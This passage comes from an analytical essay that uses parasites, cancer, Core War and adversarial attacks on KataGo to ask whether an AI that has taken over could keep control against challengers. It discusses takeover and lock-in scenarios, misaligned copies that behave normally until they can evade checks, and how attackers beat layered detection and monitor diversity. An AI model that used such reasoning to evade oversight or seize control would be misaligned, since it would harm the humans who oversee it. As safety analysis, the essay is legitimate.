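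*Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) reports a similar effect in a small combat game. Attackers that learned alongside the defenders struck from both sides in 94% of games, compared with 14% for attackers trained against defenders that moved at random. But defenders that move at random also play badly, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training against an adaptive opponent from the effect of training against a competent one.

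The complexity that Avida's hosts evolved was not a good defence in itself. When Zaman and colleagues started both sides with EQU, the hosts first escaped to easier functions, and their complexity fell until they had used up most of those. But the hosts did become better at escaping. In the most common host type, mutations that swapped one function for another in a single step were more than ten times as frequent in populations that had evolved with parasites as in those that had evolved without them. Parasites are usually the more evolvable side, but here they made their hosts more evolvable. In almost a quarter of the original runs, the parasites died out, nearly always after the hosts had evolved one of the harder functions.

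### Training against an archive

The parasites' memory in Avida evolved without anyone planning it. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) deliberately built in a memory by training each new program to beat all the earlier ones.

They used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors fight in a shared memory, typically of 8,000 cells. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including those holding its opponent's code. One kind of instruction stops any program that tries to run it, so some warriors scatter that instruction through the memory. Others make many copies of themselves or search for their opponent's code before attacking it. The last warrior still running wins. Neither side is a host, since neither lives off the other.

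Ray wrote in 1991 that Core War programs, called warriors, were unlikely to be able to evolve. Kumar and colleagues got round the fragility of ordinary code by having a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, make the changes instead of making them at random. They gave it a short manual for the game's language, asked it to write warriors or improve existing ones, then kept the versions that fought best. Selection mattered a great deal, since a warrior the model wrote without it beat only 1.7% of human-written warriors on average.

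They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Of the human-written warriors, 96% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 28% of them, so most were specialized against the opponent they were evolved to beat.

Kumar and colleagues then ran the process over many rounds, starting from 96 different human-written warriors. Each round trained a new warrior against the winners of earlier rounds, which stayed fixed. To measure generality, they tested the resulting warriors against 317 human-written ones not used in training. The average share of these that a warrior could beat or tie rose over the rounds. One of the strongest warriors beat 80% of them and beat or tied 85%.

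The archive of past opponents is probably not the whole reason. Warriors also became more general when they trained against only the most recent winner. Some of the history still carried over, though, because the search in every version started from copies of all the earlier winners. The archive had a clearer effect on cycles, in which one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Training against up to ten past winners instead of one reduced these cycles by 77%.

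The separate runs also converged on similar behaviour, though not similar code. That might mean there is one general style of play that is hard to beat. But the trend was weak, and complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds on the curve that Kumar and colleagues fitted.

The results suggest that training a defender against an archive helps it against opponents that weren't designed to beat it, and makes it less likely to lose to old strategies. But the human warriors were written without any knowledge of the evolved ones, so a harder test would be to freeze the final warrior and train a new attacker against it alone. The first experiment suggests this could be effective, since 1,000 steps of evolution per target produced a set of warriors that could beat 89% of the human ones outright.

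Researchers have run that harder test on KataGo, the strongest freely available program for the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, yet it loses to human amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo doesn't detect. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. Newly trained attackers won 91% of games against a version with extra training on such positions, 81% against one trained through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and 78% against one with a different type of neural network. The nine-round version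 reliably beat the attackers it had trained against, but the new attacker that beat it needed less than 5% of the computing spent on the defence. That attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo searched eight times as much, but another attacker still won 42% against a far deeper search. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the ring attack's success rate from 70% to 24% with a mixed network design, though only on prepared positions and against the old attacker. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, KataGo has since gained networks based on transformers, the design behind most language models, and these tests don't cover them.

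### Hosts that cannot plan

KataGo looks ahead within a game but doesn't learn from one game to the next, so it can keep losing to the same trick. The attacker was worse at Go but, unlike KataGo, could adapt. People had to notice the defeats and retrain KataGo. Defending against known attacks took comparatively little computing; in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much. A program that could recognise a new trick and retrain itself during a series of games would have been much harder to exploit, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of roughly this kind.

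The hosts in Tierra and Avida could do even less. They had no way to work out what was exploiting them, and resistance spread only when a mutation happened to provide it. The researchers, unlike the hosts, could have stopped the parasites at any time. Ray already prevented programs from overwriting each other's code, and if he had also prevented them from running it, the 45-instruction parasite could not have reproduced. Zaman and colleagues did remove every parasite from some of their populations halfway through the experiment.

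The language model in Digital Red Queen came closer to planning, because it could read a warrior's code and suggest improvements. But it had access to neither the opponent's code nor the results of the fights, so much of the improvement still came from trial and error. None of these experiments included a defender that could study its attacker, rewrite itself and change the rules of the computer they shared, as an entrenched AI might be able to.

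## Would an AI with fixed goals be worn down by those it rules?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that any ruler, even an AI, could keep control forever. He raised the question on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, soon after William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out in 2022. MacAskill and others in the movement worry about lock-in, in which one set of values permanently dominates the world. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes one way this could happen, in which decision-makers write a constitution, build a highly capable AI whose goal is to enforce it, and give the AI enough power to do so.

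### Miller's dilemma

Miller began with human rulers. Any population that reproduces with mutation, recombination and selection keeps changing, so after thousands of generations the people under a world government would differ from those its founders knew how to control. The rulers would change too. A dictator may want their family to rule forever, but children inherit a random half of each parent's genes and tend to be less exceptional than an exceptional parent.

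Miller at first made an exception for AI rulers that were somehow immune to evolution and learning. When a commenter took up that exception, he argued that such immunity wouldn't save the regime. An AI with locked-in values would be "a sitting duck for coevolution". The beings it exploited would be under strong selection to find its weaknesses, and they would eventually stumble on tricks that worked, as gazelles would against a cheetah that could not adapt. An AI that could adapt might keep ahead of its subjects, but Miller thought its values would then change as well, so the aims and nature of its oppression would not be permanent.

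He called this an intuition that could easily be wrong, and asked whether anybody had worked it out properly.

### What selection would favour

One commenter replied that technology could easily outpace biological evolution. A world government might engineer its subjects to be docile, or use mind-reading and surveillance to prevent revolts. It might sterilise everyone and raise new children in artificial wombs. If rulers stopped ageing, they would never have to hand over power.

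Engineering and sterilisation expose a gap in Miller's argument. Selection favours the traits that leave more descendants under the regime, and resistance may not be one of them. If the AI lets obedient people have more children, it will breed obedience, as farmers have bred cattle that are easier to handle than their wild ancestors.

Even if the AI did not interfere with human reproduction, selection would do little to encourage revolt. A rebel who helps to bring down the regime takes a large personal risk, but the descendants of people who stayed at home benefit just as much as the rebel's own. Someone who quietly evades surveillance or hides food from the authorities keeps most of the benefit for themselves and their family. Miller's mechanism should therefore make people better at living under the AI and cheating it, which could let them persist for a very long time without displacing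 it.

Another commenter suggested that people already run something like a totalitarian state for farm animals and could probably run it permanently. Miller doubted that it would last thousands of generations, because people will find ways to grow meat without raising animals. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted human labour would find a more efficient substitute. The danger would then be extinction, and endless oppression would be unlikely. Miller had raised a similar point about the engineered subjects, asking why anyone would keep docile people when machines could do the work.

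He may well be right about an AI that keeps people for what they produce. But in his account, the animals' captivity ends because the farmers no longer need them, not because the animals wear the farmers down. His account also doesn't cover an AI whose goal is about people, such as enforcing a constitution on them, because that AI couldn't replace its subjects without failing at its goal.

### Human generations and AI revisions

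Another reply was that people and other mammals don't seem to be coevolving in any way that matters, and that an AI might likewise change too fast for humans to coevolve with it. Rough numbers support this. Suppose one person in 1,000 carries a heritable trait that helps against the AI, and that carriers have more surviving children. The table shows how long the trait would take to spread to half the population, assuming 25-year generations, and how many times an AI would have revised its methods by then if it did so monthly.

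| Extra children for carriers | Generations | Years | Revisions by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 690 | 17,000 | 210,000 |
| 10% | 73 | 1,800 | 22,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 250 | 3,000 |

The last row shows adaptation about as fast as that of Australia's rabbits to myxomatosis, an unusually deadly disease. People would adapt more slowly than an AI, as they do than HIV, but unlike HIV, the AI would also be more intelligent than they are.

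People can discover a trick and teach it to others the same day, which gives them a much better chance than waiting for natural selection would. But the contest is then one of learning and planning, where the AI's intelligence helps it most, and the biological argument adds little. Subjects that were themselves programs could change as fast as the AI ruling them, but they would be a different kind of challenger from humans.

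### Fixed goals and changing methods

The weakest step in the dilemma is the assumption that an AI with fixed goals would also have fixed methods. Miller's cheetah loses because it can't change how it hunts, not because its goal is still to catch gazelles.

Vertebrates combine a stable design with flexible methods. An animal keeps nearly the same genome all its life, yet that genome builds an immune system that can adapt within days to an invader none of the animal's ancestors ever met. Human institutions can also keep a goal while changing their methods, as the smallpox campaign did. Similarly, KataGo's developers retrained it to resist the ring attack without changing its objective of winning at Go.

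An AI could in principle do the same, keeping its goal fixed while changing how it pursues it. It would then respond to each trick its subjects tried, and they could not count on its goal softening.

An AI can easily keep a goal unchanged if it stores the goal as data, separately from everything it learns. Suppose it keeps three copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of corruption in a given year, and repairs any copy that differs from the other two. If failures are independent, the chance of two copies failing in the same year is about three in a trillion.

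### When learning changes the goal

The best argument for Miller's view is that an AI may not be able to separate its goals from its abilities so neatly. In present-day language models, whatever serves as a goal is spread through the same billions of numbers as the model's knowledge and skills, so training that improves the skills can also alter the goal. An AI that rewrote itself thousands of times could accidentally change its goals in any of those rewrites. The immune system has a similar problem. It makes receptors at random, so some bind to the body's own tissues. The body destroys most of the cells that carry these receptors, but enough survive to cause autoimmune diseases such as type 1 diabetes.

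A perfectly preserved goal still needs interpretation. An AI told to protect citizens' rights would eventually have to decide whether a copied mind was a citizen, and its answer might depend on what it had learned since receiving that instruction. It could keep an old version of itself to approve each revision, but the old version would be less capable than the new one and might miss a subtle change.

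So it is quite possible that an AI that kept adapting for thousands of years would end up with different goals. This would help its subjects only if the goals changed in their favour. They might influence the change by controlling what the AI learned from, which seems more promising than waiting for their own genes to improve. Otherwise, the second half of Miller's dilemma implies only that the subjects will get a ruler with new aims, not that the ruler will fall.

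An AI's goals could also change as it copies itself. An AI that ran the world would probably act through many copies. If the copies differed slightly, and some differences helped a copy gain more computing power or make more copies, those differences would spread whether or not they served the original goal. The AI would then have to control its copies as well as its subjects.

### How large animals control their cells

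The commenter who listed the technologies also pointed out that multicellular animals have kept control of their cells for several hundred million years. The commenter compared this to a society suppressing dissent, but it is closer to the problem of an AI and its copies, because all of a body's cells descend from one cell and start with nearly the same genes. The control fails in cancer, when a cell acquires a particular set of mutations, escapes the limits on its growth, and multiplies, harming the rest of the body.

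If every cell carried the same risk, large animals could hardly exist. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, illustrates this by giving each cell a one-in-a-million chance of turning cancerous over some period. The chance that at least one of C cells does so is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^C

which is about 1% for an animal with 10,000 cells, 63% for one with a million and 95% for one with three million. A person has tens of trillions.

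Lifespan should make the difference even greater. Many cancers need five or six mutations, so the risk climbs steeply with time. According to *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* (Lynch, 2025), the British epidemiologist Richard Peto suggested that a species' intrinsic risk should be roughly proportional to Dt⁶, where D is its body size and t its lifespan. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, so their intrinsic risk should be 1,000 × 30⁶, or about 700 billion, times that of a mouse. Yet the two species get cancer at broadly similar rates, a mismatch biologists call Peto's paradox.

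Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer risk across mammals*, tested whether larger species get more cancer, using post-mortem records of 11,840 zoo animals from 191 species. Body mass explained less than 1% of the variation in cancer deaths between species. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, reported that larger species do get more cancer, and rejected the paradox. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025) also found that cancer rose with body mass, after adjusting for the length of pregnancy.

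Much of this dispute is about what the paradox claims. Simons notes that Butler and colleagues found a rise from about 2.5% to 7% over what works out to a roughly 3,000-fold range of body mass. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, likewise object that Peto never predicted a complete lack of correlation. He was puzzled by the absence of an enormous increase. The data are also rather thin. In *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) reanalysed several datasets and found that heavier mammals had more malignant tumours but fewer deaths from cancer, though both estimates were very uncertain. Large animals may get somewhat more cancer than small ones, but not nearly in proportion to their number of cells and length of life.

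Taller people and larger dogs do get more cancer than smaller members of their species, as expected. They have more cells but much the same defences, whereas elephants and mice have had time to evolve different defences.

### Why a few more safeguards are enough

Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, estimated how much extra defence an elephant needs, using the formula

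p = C(ukT)^M

Here p is the risk of a given cancer, C the number of stem cells that could start it, u the mutation rate per division, k the number of divisions a year, T the years of reproductive life, and M the number of mutations the cancer requires. The formula works as a probability only when p is small.

Take bowel cancer in the rock hyrax, a three-kilogram relative of the elephant. Nunney assumed that the cancer needs four mutations, and chose a mutation rate that gives the hyrax a risk of 0.1%. It has about 10 million of the relevant stem cells, and over 11 years each has a 0.32% chance of acquiring any one of the mutations, so

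p = 10⁷ × 0.0032⁴ = 0.001

An elephant has about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ of these cells and reproduces until about 65, which raises the chance of each mutation to 1.9%. With the hyrax's defences it would get

1.3 × 10¹⁰ × 0.019⁴ = 1,700

or about 1,700 bowel cancers in its reproductive life. But every further mutation that a cancer needs divides this number by about 53, so between three and four more bring the risk back to 0.1%. It usually takes two mutations to disable a tumour-suppressor gene, because a cell has two copies of it. An animal 1,300 times as heavy as a hyrax, with a reproductive life six times as long, can therefore manage with about two more such genes.

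A lower mutation rate helps too. *The Crazy Biology* reports that the body cells of longer-lived mammals acquire fewer mutations per year. *Solutions to Peto's paradox revealed by mathematical modelling* (Caulin, Graham and colleagues, 2015) found that a two- to threefold reduction could be enough even for whales, which have 1,000 times as many cells as people. In Nunney's model, however, an elephant relying on this alone would need more than a 200-fold reduction to control liver cancer.

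### The elephant's extra genes

The best-known candidate for such a defence is the gene TP53. Its protein, p53, responds to damaged DNA by stopping a cell from dividing or making it destroy itself. Humans have one TP53 gene. Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion*, found 20 copies in the elephant genome and reported that the number had risen as the elephant's ancestors grew larger. Elephant cells are unusually quick to destroy themselves when their DNA is damaged, and Gaughran, Pless and Stearns (2016), in *How elephants beat cancer*, attributed the animals' low cancer risk to this.

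Nunney doubts most of this story. The 19 extra genes all descend from one copy that was broken before it multiplied. That copy could specify at most 157 of the protein's 390 amino acids, and 14 of the 19 now specify 88 or fewer. The genes show no convincing sign of natural selection, and their number grew exponentially at a steady rate, as expected if the surrounding DNA sometimes duplicated and the duplicates spread by chance. African forest elephants have more than 20 of the extra genes even though their ancestors shrank. One or two of the copies may still be useful, since mouse cells given the most active one became slightly more likely to destroy themselves after DNA damage.

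Nunney's other objection, which matters more for an AI, is that the broken copies could probably help only by boosting the one intact TP53 gene, so a cell that lost that gene would lose the benefit of all the others. Safeguards reduce risk as steeply as in the formula only if each has to fail separately. Levine and Hainaut (2026) report in *The TP53 gene contains a diversity box* that at least half of all cancers have mutations that inactivate p53, and that many others bypass it in other ways.

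### Why bodies still fail

About 39% of people in the United States will be diagnosed with cancer at some point, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Bigger, Heavier Animals May Get More Cancer Than Others*. Cancer killed more than a fifth of adults in some of the zoo species that Vincze and colleagues studied. Elephants apparently do better, but Compton and colleagues note that estimates of how many Asian elephants get malignant tumours range from 0.4% to 14.6%.

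These failures occur partly because selection for cancer defences weakens once an animal has finished reproducing. Nunney cites evidence that human tissues with the fastest-dividing stem cells become increasingly prone to cancer, compared with other tissues, in just those later years. Defences also use energy and interfere with other functions, so an animal with the best protection against cancer might leave fewer offspring than one with adequate protection.

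These reasons need not apply to an AI, which has no age after which its survival stops mattering and could devote a lot of resources to security. It could also compare each copy's code with a stored original, which a cell can't do because it has no master copy of its genome. But cancer cells can't plan, while a copy of the AI whose goals had changed might understand the checks and behave normally until it could evade them. If all the checks relied on the same program, one flaw in it could defeat them all at once, much as losing TP53 would defeat an elephant's defenses against cancer.

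Animals also evolved their defences through an enormous number of failures, as bodies that controlled their cells badly died young and others reproduced in their place. A single AI that ruled the whole world would have no rivals to take over if it failed, although it could run tests on isolated copies of itself. A failure of control also doesn't put the rebels in charge. A tumour dies with the body it kills, except in the few transmissible cancers, and people who depended on a collapsing AI for food and power might suffer badly too.

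Very good but imperfect control will fail eventually. If the AI had a constant 1% chance of losing control in any century, it would have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years, so Miller would be right that its rule was not permanent. But he had asked the forum how oppression could last more than a hundred generations. The AI would have a 78% chance of lasting a hundred generations of 25 years each, or 2,500 years.

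## How much like a parasite would an AI challenger be?

HIV makes about ten billion particles a day, evolves far faster than its human host, and does not have to replace that host. A challenger facing an entrenched AI would probably be worse off in all three respects, though it would have some advantages that no virus has.

### Numbers and cheap failures

Nearly all of HIV's particles fail, but this does the virus little harm because others replace them the same day. An AI challenger needs computing power for every copy of itself, and an incumbent that controls most of the world's chips and electricity can keep the number of copies small. Failure would also be more dangerous for the challenger. The immune system takes about a week to respond to a new invader and then targets only what it has encountered, whereas an incumbent that caught one attempt might work out who was behind it and shut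 the challenger down permanently.

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, modelled how much numbers help an attacker. Suppose a target has n layers of defence and each attempt has a chance p of getting through each layer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets through every layer is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

If each layer of defense fails with probability p, each extra layer multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by about 1/p, so relatively few extra layers can offset a huge increase in attacks. For example, if each layer fails 43% of the time, ten layers keep the risk that any of five attacks succeeds to 0.1%. Seventeen more layers would keep the risk at that level for five million attacks.

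An attacker that learns does much better, because it can work through the layers one at a time. With 15 layers that each stop 95% of attempts, it fails 285 times on average before it has beaten them all. The defender has to catch it before it finishes. Lohn gives each attempt a 5% chance of detection, assumes that the defender repairs every layer after detecting an attacker, and lets 100,000 separate attackers try. In this model, the chance that any of them succeeds is under 5%.

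That figure is too low, because the calculation treats every attacker as needing the average number of attempts. Some would be lucky and need far fewer. Allowing for luck, one attacker's chance is

(0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.95))¹⁵ = 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000, and the chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers succeeds is about 99%. Doubling the layers to 30 brings this down to 0.02%, so Lohn's main point survives. But numbers matter a great deal to a weak attacker. A hundred thousand challengers would almost certainly beat the 15 layers, and a single challenger almost certainly wouldn't.

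A challenger could still fail without serious consequences if it practised where the incumbent couldn't see. The programs that beat KataGo at Go trained against a fixed version of it, and losing did them no harm. An incumbent would presumably guard copies of itself closely to prevent this kind of practice.

### A host that can change itself

Between two AIs, the one with more computing power for experiments would probably adapt faster, and that would normally be the incumbent. The challenger would then lack the faster adaptation that explains much of HIV's success. It might still adapt faster if it were small and needed little computing power to retrain, while the incumbent was enormous and cautious.

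The incumbent AI could also search its own code for weaknesses, run tests on copies of itself and redesign the computers that both sides use. A caterpillar can't even discover that a virus has disabled its moulting hormone. People eradicated smallpox with far less control over their own bodies than an AI could have over its code and hardware.

The incumbent might not dare to change everything, though. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a misaligned AI that judges it too risky to design its own successor, because it would have to solve the alignment problem in secret to be sure that the successor shared its goals. An incumbent with the same worry could repair the software around it but leave its own mind alone, including any blind spots like KataGo's. An aligned challenger would have the same difficulty improving itself, so the incumbent's caution helps only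 a challenger that can already exploit the remaining weaknesses.

### Staying is not enough

Natural selection favors parasites that leave descendants, which they can do for millions of years without taking over from the host. An AI challenger that lasted that long without taking over would have failed, because taking over is its goal.

The closest thing to a planned parasite is "digital vermin", an option considered in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer's report for the American research institute RAND. The Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) describes the vermin as self-modifying programs that would colonise networks and compete with the rogue AI for computing resources. Vermeer considers the idea speculative, doubts it would work against a sophisticated AI, and warns that people might lose control of the vermin as well.

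Evolution gives another reason for doubt. If the vermin copied and modified themselves, selection would favour whichever versions spread best. A version that took a little computing power and avoided provoking the AI could easily outlast one that fought it, much as milder strains of myxoma virus replaced the original. Selection also wouldn't make the vermin prefer the rogue AI's computers to a hospital's. Their designers could try to build in that preference, but it would have to survive the vermin's changes to themselves.

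Persistence could still help a challenger if the incumbent later weakened for some other reason. The fungus *Candida albicans* used to cause disease only rarely, but it became a major pathogen during the twentieth century, without any genetic change, because more people had weakened immune systems (Casadevall, 2025, *Is pathogen prediction possible?*). A challenger that had survived quietly might likewise gain a great deal, though mainly because of whatever had weakened the incumbent.

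### Selection and design

A parasite has to wait for a useful mutation, but a challenger could work out what it needs. The difference is largest when several changes are useful only together. HIV almost never produces three particular mutations at once by chance, but a designer who knew which three were needed could include them from the start.

The main disagreement in a 2026 online debate about chatbot personas was how much it matters what a persona wants. In 2025 some people's chatbots, especially those running OpenAI's GPT-4o, had taken on similar mystical personas and encouraged their users to post texts that could bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. One side of the debate treated the spreading pattern as a parasite, with both people and models as its hosts, and held that what the persona wants matters little. A persona might sincerely wish its user well and still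 belong to a pattern that spreads by harming people, because the versions that spread best are the ones that last. This side also predicted that if AI companies blocked the personas, versions that were harder to detect would replace them within months, even if nobody had designed them to avoid detection.

Critics answered that language models get their behaviour from training, and that copying a model introduces no errors for selection to work on. A capable AI could also predict what text would influence its target and write it directly. Unlike a tapeworm, it might behave like a parasite while that served its goals and then switch to another strategy.

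Defenders of the biological view replied that selection and design often work together. People improved their methods of preparing food over many generations without knowing why the methods worked. A large population tries far more possibilities than one reasoner can consider, and finds out what happens. Selection can also favour patterns that spread without any bad intentions, which a screen for bad intentions can miss.

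The participants had the rough impression that the personas were perhaps half as common by then, and some participants credited OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o. If they are right, removing a host did more to stop the parasite than anyone's efforts to fight it. An incumbent could similarly retire whatever software a challenger depended on.

An AI challenger could use design to make up for having few attempts, but it would need an accurate model of the incumbent, which would probably be more intelligent and have good reason to keep its workings secret. The incumbent can use design too. Still, design gives the challenger an advantage over a virus, because a designed challenger might succeed on its first attempt, which a virus could do only by luck.

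### Identical copies

A parasite that can infect one member of a species often can't infect another. An incumbent that acted through a million identical copies would not have this protection. Suppose a trick has a 1% chance of working on any one design, and the incumbent stays in control as long as most of its copies resist. If all the copies are identical, the trick has a 1% chance of defeating the whole system. If the copies are split equally among three designs that fail independently, it has a 0.03% chance of defeating at least two of the designs.

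The incumbent could therefore run several different AIs, but it is hard to make them fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Two models were more likely to match if they came from the same developer or shared a base design. More accurate models also matched more often, which suggests that as models improve, their remaining mistakes become more alike.

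*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three equally good forecasters reduces error variance by only 15% at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% at 0.2. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers or model families may overstate a system's diversity.

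The most direct test used software. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had five coding agents, running 23 models between them, write the same program in three programming languages. The program decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They kept the 48 versions that passed initial tests and ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

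Diversity did help when Ron and colleagues combined the programs into every possible group of three and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one. Of the 17,296 trios, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 must therefore have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than the average for a single program.

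Some researchers doubt that AI models are as alike as this work suggests. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended prompts and found that the most similar answers often came from different models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that answers to the same prompt tend to score as similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed the original study's similarity threshold, though that study's own pairs passed two to three times as often. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that models' measured excess agreement can almost vanish, depending on how much agreement the analyst expects.

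This is a good objection to claims that models agree too much, but it matters less for security. If one trick works on two models, the attacker benefits whether they share an unusual flaw or both fail because the problem is hard. A better reason for caution is that most of these studies measured wrong answers and similar prose, which may be weak evidence of how well models resist deliberate attack. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which is mainly about hiring, also warns against condemning uniform algorithms based on a quick analogy with crops.

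Uniformity lets the incumbent repair every copy at once, while resistance takes generations to spread through a host species. Copies that think differently may also come to want different things, so if the incumbent diversified to protect itself from outsiders, it would have more to fear from its own copies. It might have trouble producing variety anyway. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models were much better than people at choosing the same option as each other and much worse at choosing different ones.

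Similarity between the challenger and the incumbent could help either one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model that writes software tends to miss its own kind of mistake when it checks its work. An incumbent that relied on copies of itself for inspection would have this problem, and a different kind of challenger might see what the copies missed. A challenger built similarly could learn something about the incumbent by studying itself, but it would probably share the incumbent's blind spots.

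### The parasites that failed

Everyone who argues from parasites cites parasites that succeeded. The lineages that failed at parasitism died out, mostly without leaving a trace. The argument is therefore subject to survivorship bias, the error of judging a strategy only by the cases where it worked.

One way to correct for this is to ask what share of all microbes can cause disease in people. *What are pathogens, and what have they done to and for us?* (Balloux and van Dorp, 2017) puts the share at about one species in a billion.

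That figure is based on roughly 1,400 known pathogens and an estimated trillion microbial species, and the estimate of a trillion is highly contested. *A census-based estimate of Earth's bacterial and archaeal diversity* (Louca, Mazel and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1.7 billion gene sequences from 492 studies and estimated that there are only about a million species of bacteria and archaea (single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria). *More support for Earth's massive microbiome* (Lennon and Locey, 2020) reanalysed the same data and defended an estimate of a trillion or more.

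Casadevall uses a middle figure of a billion bacterial species. *The proportional lack of archaeal pathogens* instead counts only bacteria that were in a database in 2011, including unnamed ones. The table's low estimate uses the 1,513 species in *A comprehensive list of bacterial pathogens infecting humans* (2022).

| Pathogens counted | Species they come from | Share |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,400, of all kinds | 1 trillion microbes (high estimate) | 1 in 700 million |
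| 1,521 bacteria | 1 billion bacteria (middle estimate) | 1 in 660,000 |
| 1,513 bacteria | 1 million bacteria and archaea (low estimate) | 1 in 660 |
| 538 bacteria | 151,514 bacteria in a database | 1 in 280 |

The highest share is about 2.5 million times the lowest, so "one in a billion" is too uncertain to quote as a measurement. The count of pathogens is also incomplete. *Roles for Pathogen Interference in Influenza Vaccination* notes that it rose by 50% between estimates from 2005 and 2012. But in every row of the table, the great majority of microbes are not known to cause disease in people. Casadevall infers that the traits needed to cause disease are rare, that human defences are formidable, or both. He adds that removing a single trait, such as a toxin, often makes a pathogen harmless.

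However, this share is not a success rate. Many microbes live in soil or water and never come near a person. *In the Shadow of Medicine* classifies about 52% of microbes as free-living, based on one large set of samples. A single species may also make trillions of attempts a day, so counting species doesn't count attempts. Many microbes get into people and persist without causing disease. An average person carries about as many bacteria as human cells, and nearly all of those bacteria are harmless. The share of microbes that achieve the first two of the four outcomes must therefore be higher than the share that do harm.

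The ratio shows that being small and simple is not an advantage in itself. HIV is a very unusual virus, and an arbitrary weak agent has little in common with it. But the ratio doesn't give the odds for a challenger, because somebody would have designed the challenger for its task, unlike soil bacteria, which nobody designed to infect people.

Survivorship bias affects the hosts too. Species that parasites wiped out long ago are missing from the list of hosts, so displacement may look rarer than it has been. Living hosts also have defences that survived hundreds of millions of years of attack. An incumbent AI would have beaten its rivals to gain power, but its defences might never have faced a serious challenger, like those of the frogs that had never been exposed to the chytrid fungus.

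### Can a defender close every flaw?

An incumbent could make up for its inexperience by finding its own weaknesses first. The AI researcher Richard Socher, in *AI Safety Paradox*, argues that cheap intelligence makes this possible. If a defender has a budget B and it costs c to find and fix one flaw, the defender can fix

N = B / c

flaws. With a million flaws and a budget of $1 billion, a cost of $10,000 per flaw leaves 90% of them open, and a cost of $1,000 leaves none. An attacker needs only one flaw, but that advantage disappears when there are none left. Socher has human defenders in mind and means the argument to be reassuring. It favours whichever side can afford to fix everything, though, and after a takeover that would be the incumbent.

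Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* reaches a similar conclusion from formal models. As both sides invest more, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later. To see why, suppose a system has ten flaws, each side has the same chance of finding any one of them, and the attacker succeeds if it finds one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
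|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

The result depends heavily on the number of flaws. With 1,000 flaws instead of ten, the attacker would almost certainly succeed even if each side found 99% of them.

In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found in the web browser Firefox. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could finally find them all. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had helped to find 81 more, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). This is consistent with Mozilla's claim, because a finite number of flaws can still be more than one model finds. The fall from 271 to 81 doesn't show that the flaws are running out, since the searches used different models and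 perhaps very different amounts of effort.

Repairs also take work. The Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*). The security expert Bruce Schneier agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can get fixes to users quickly (2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). Speed matters for a browser because a published fix can reveal a flaw before users have the update (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). An incumbent AI that ran all its own copies could update them together without publishing the fix.

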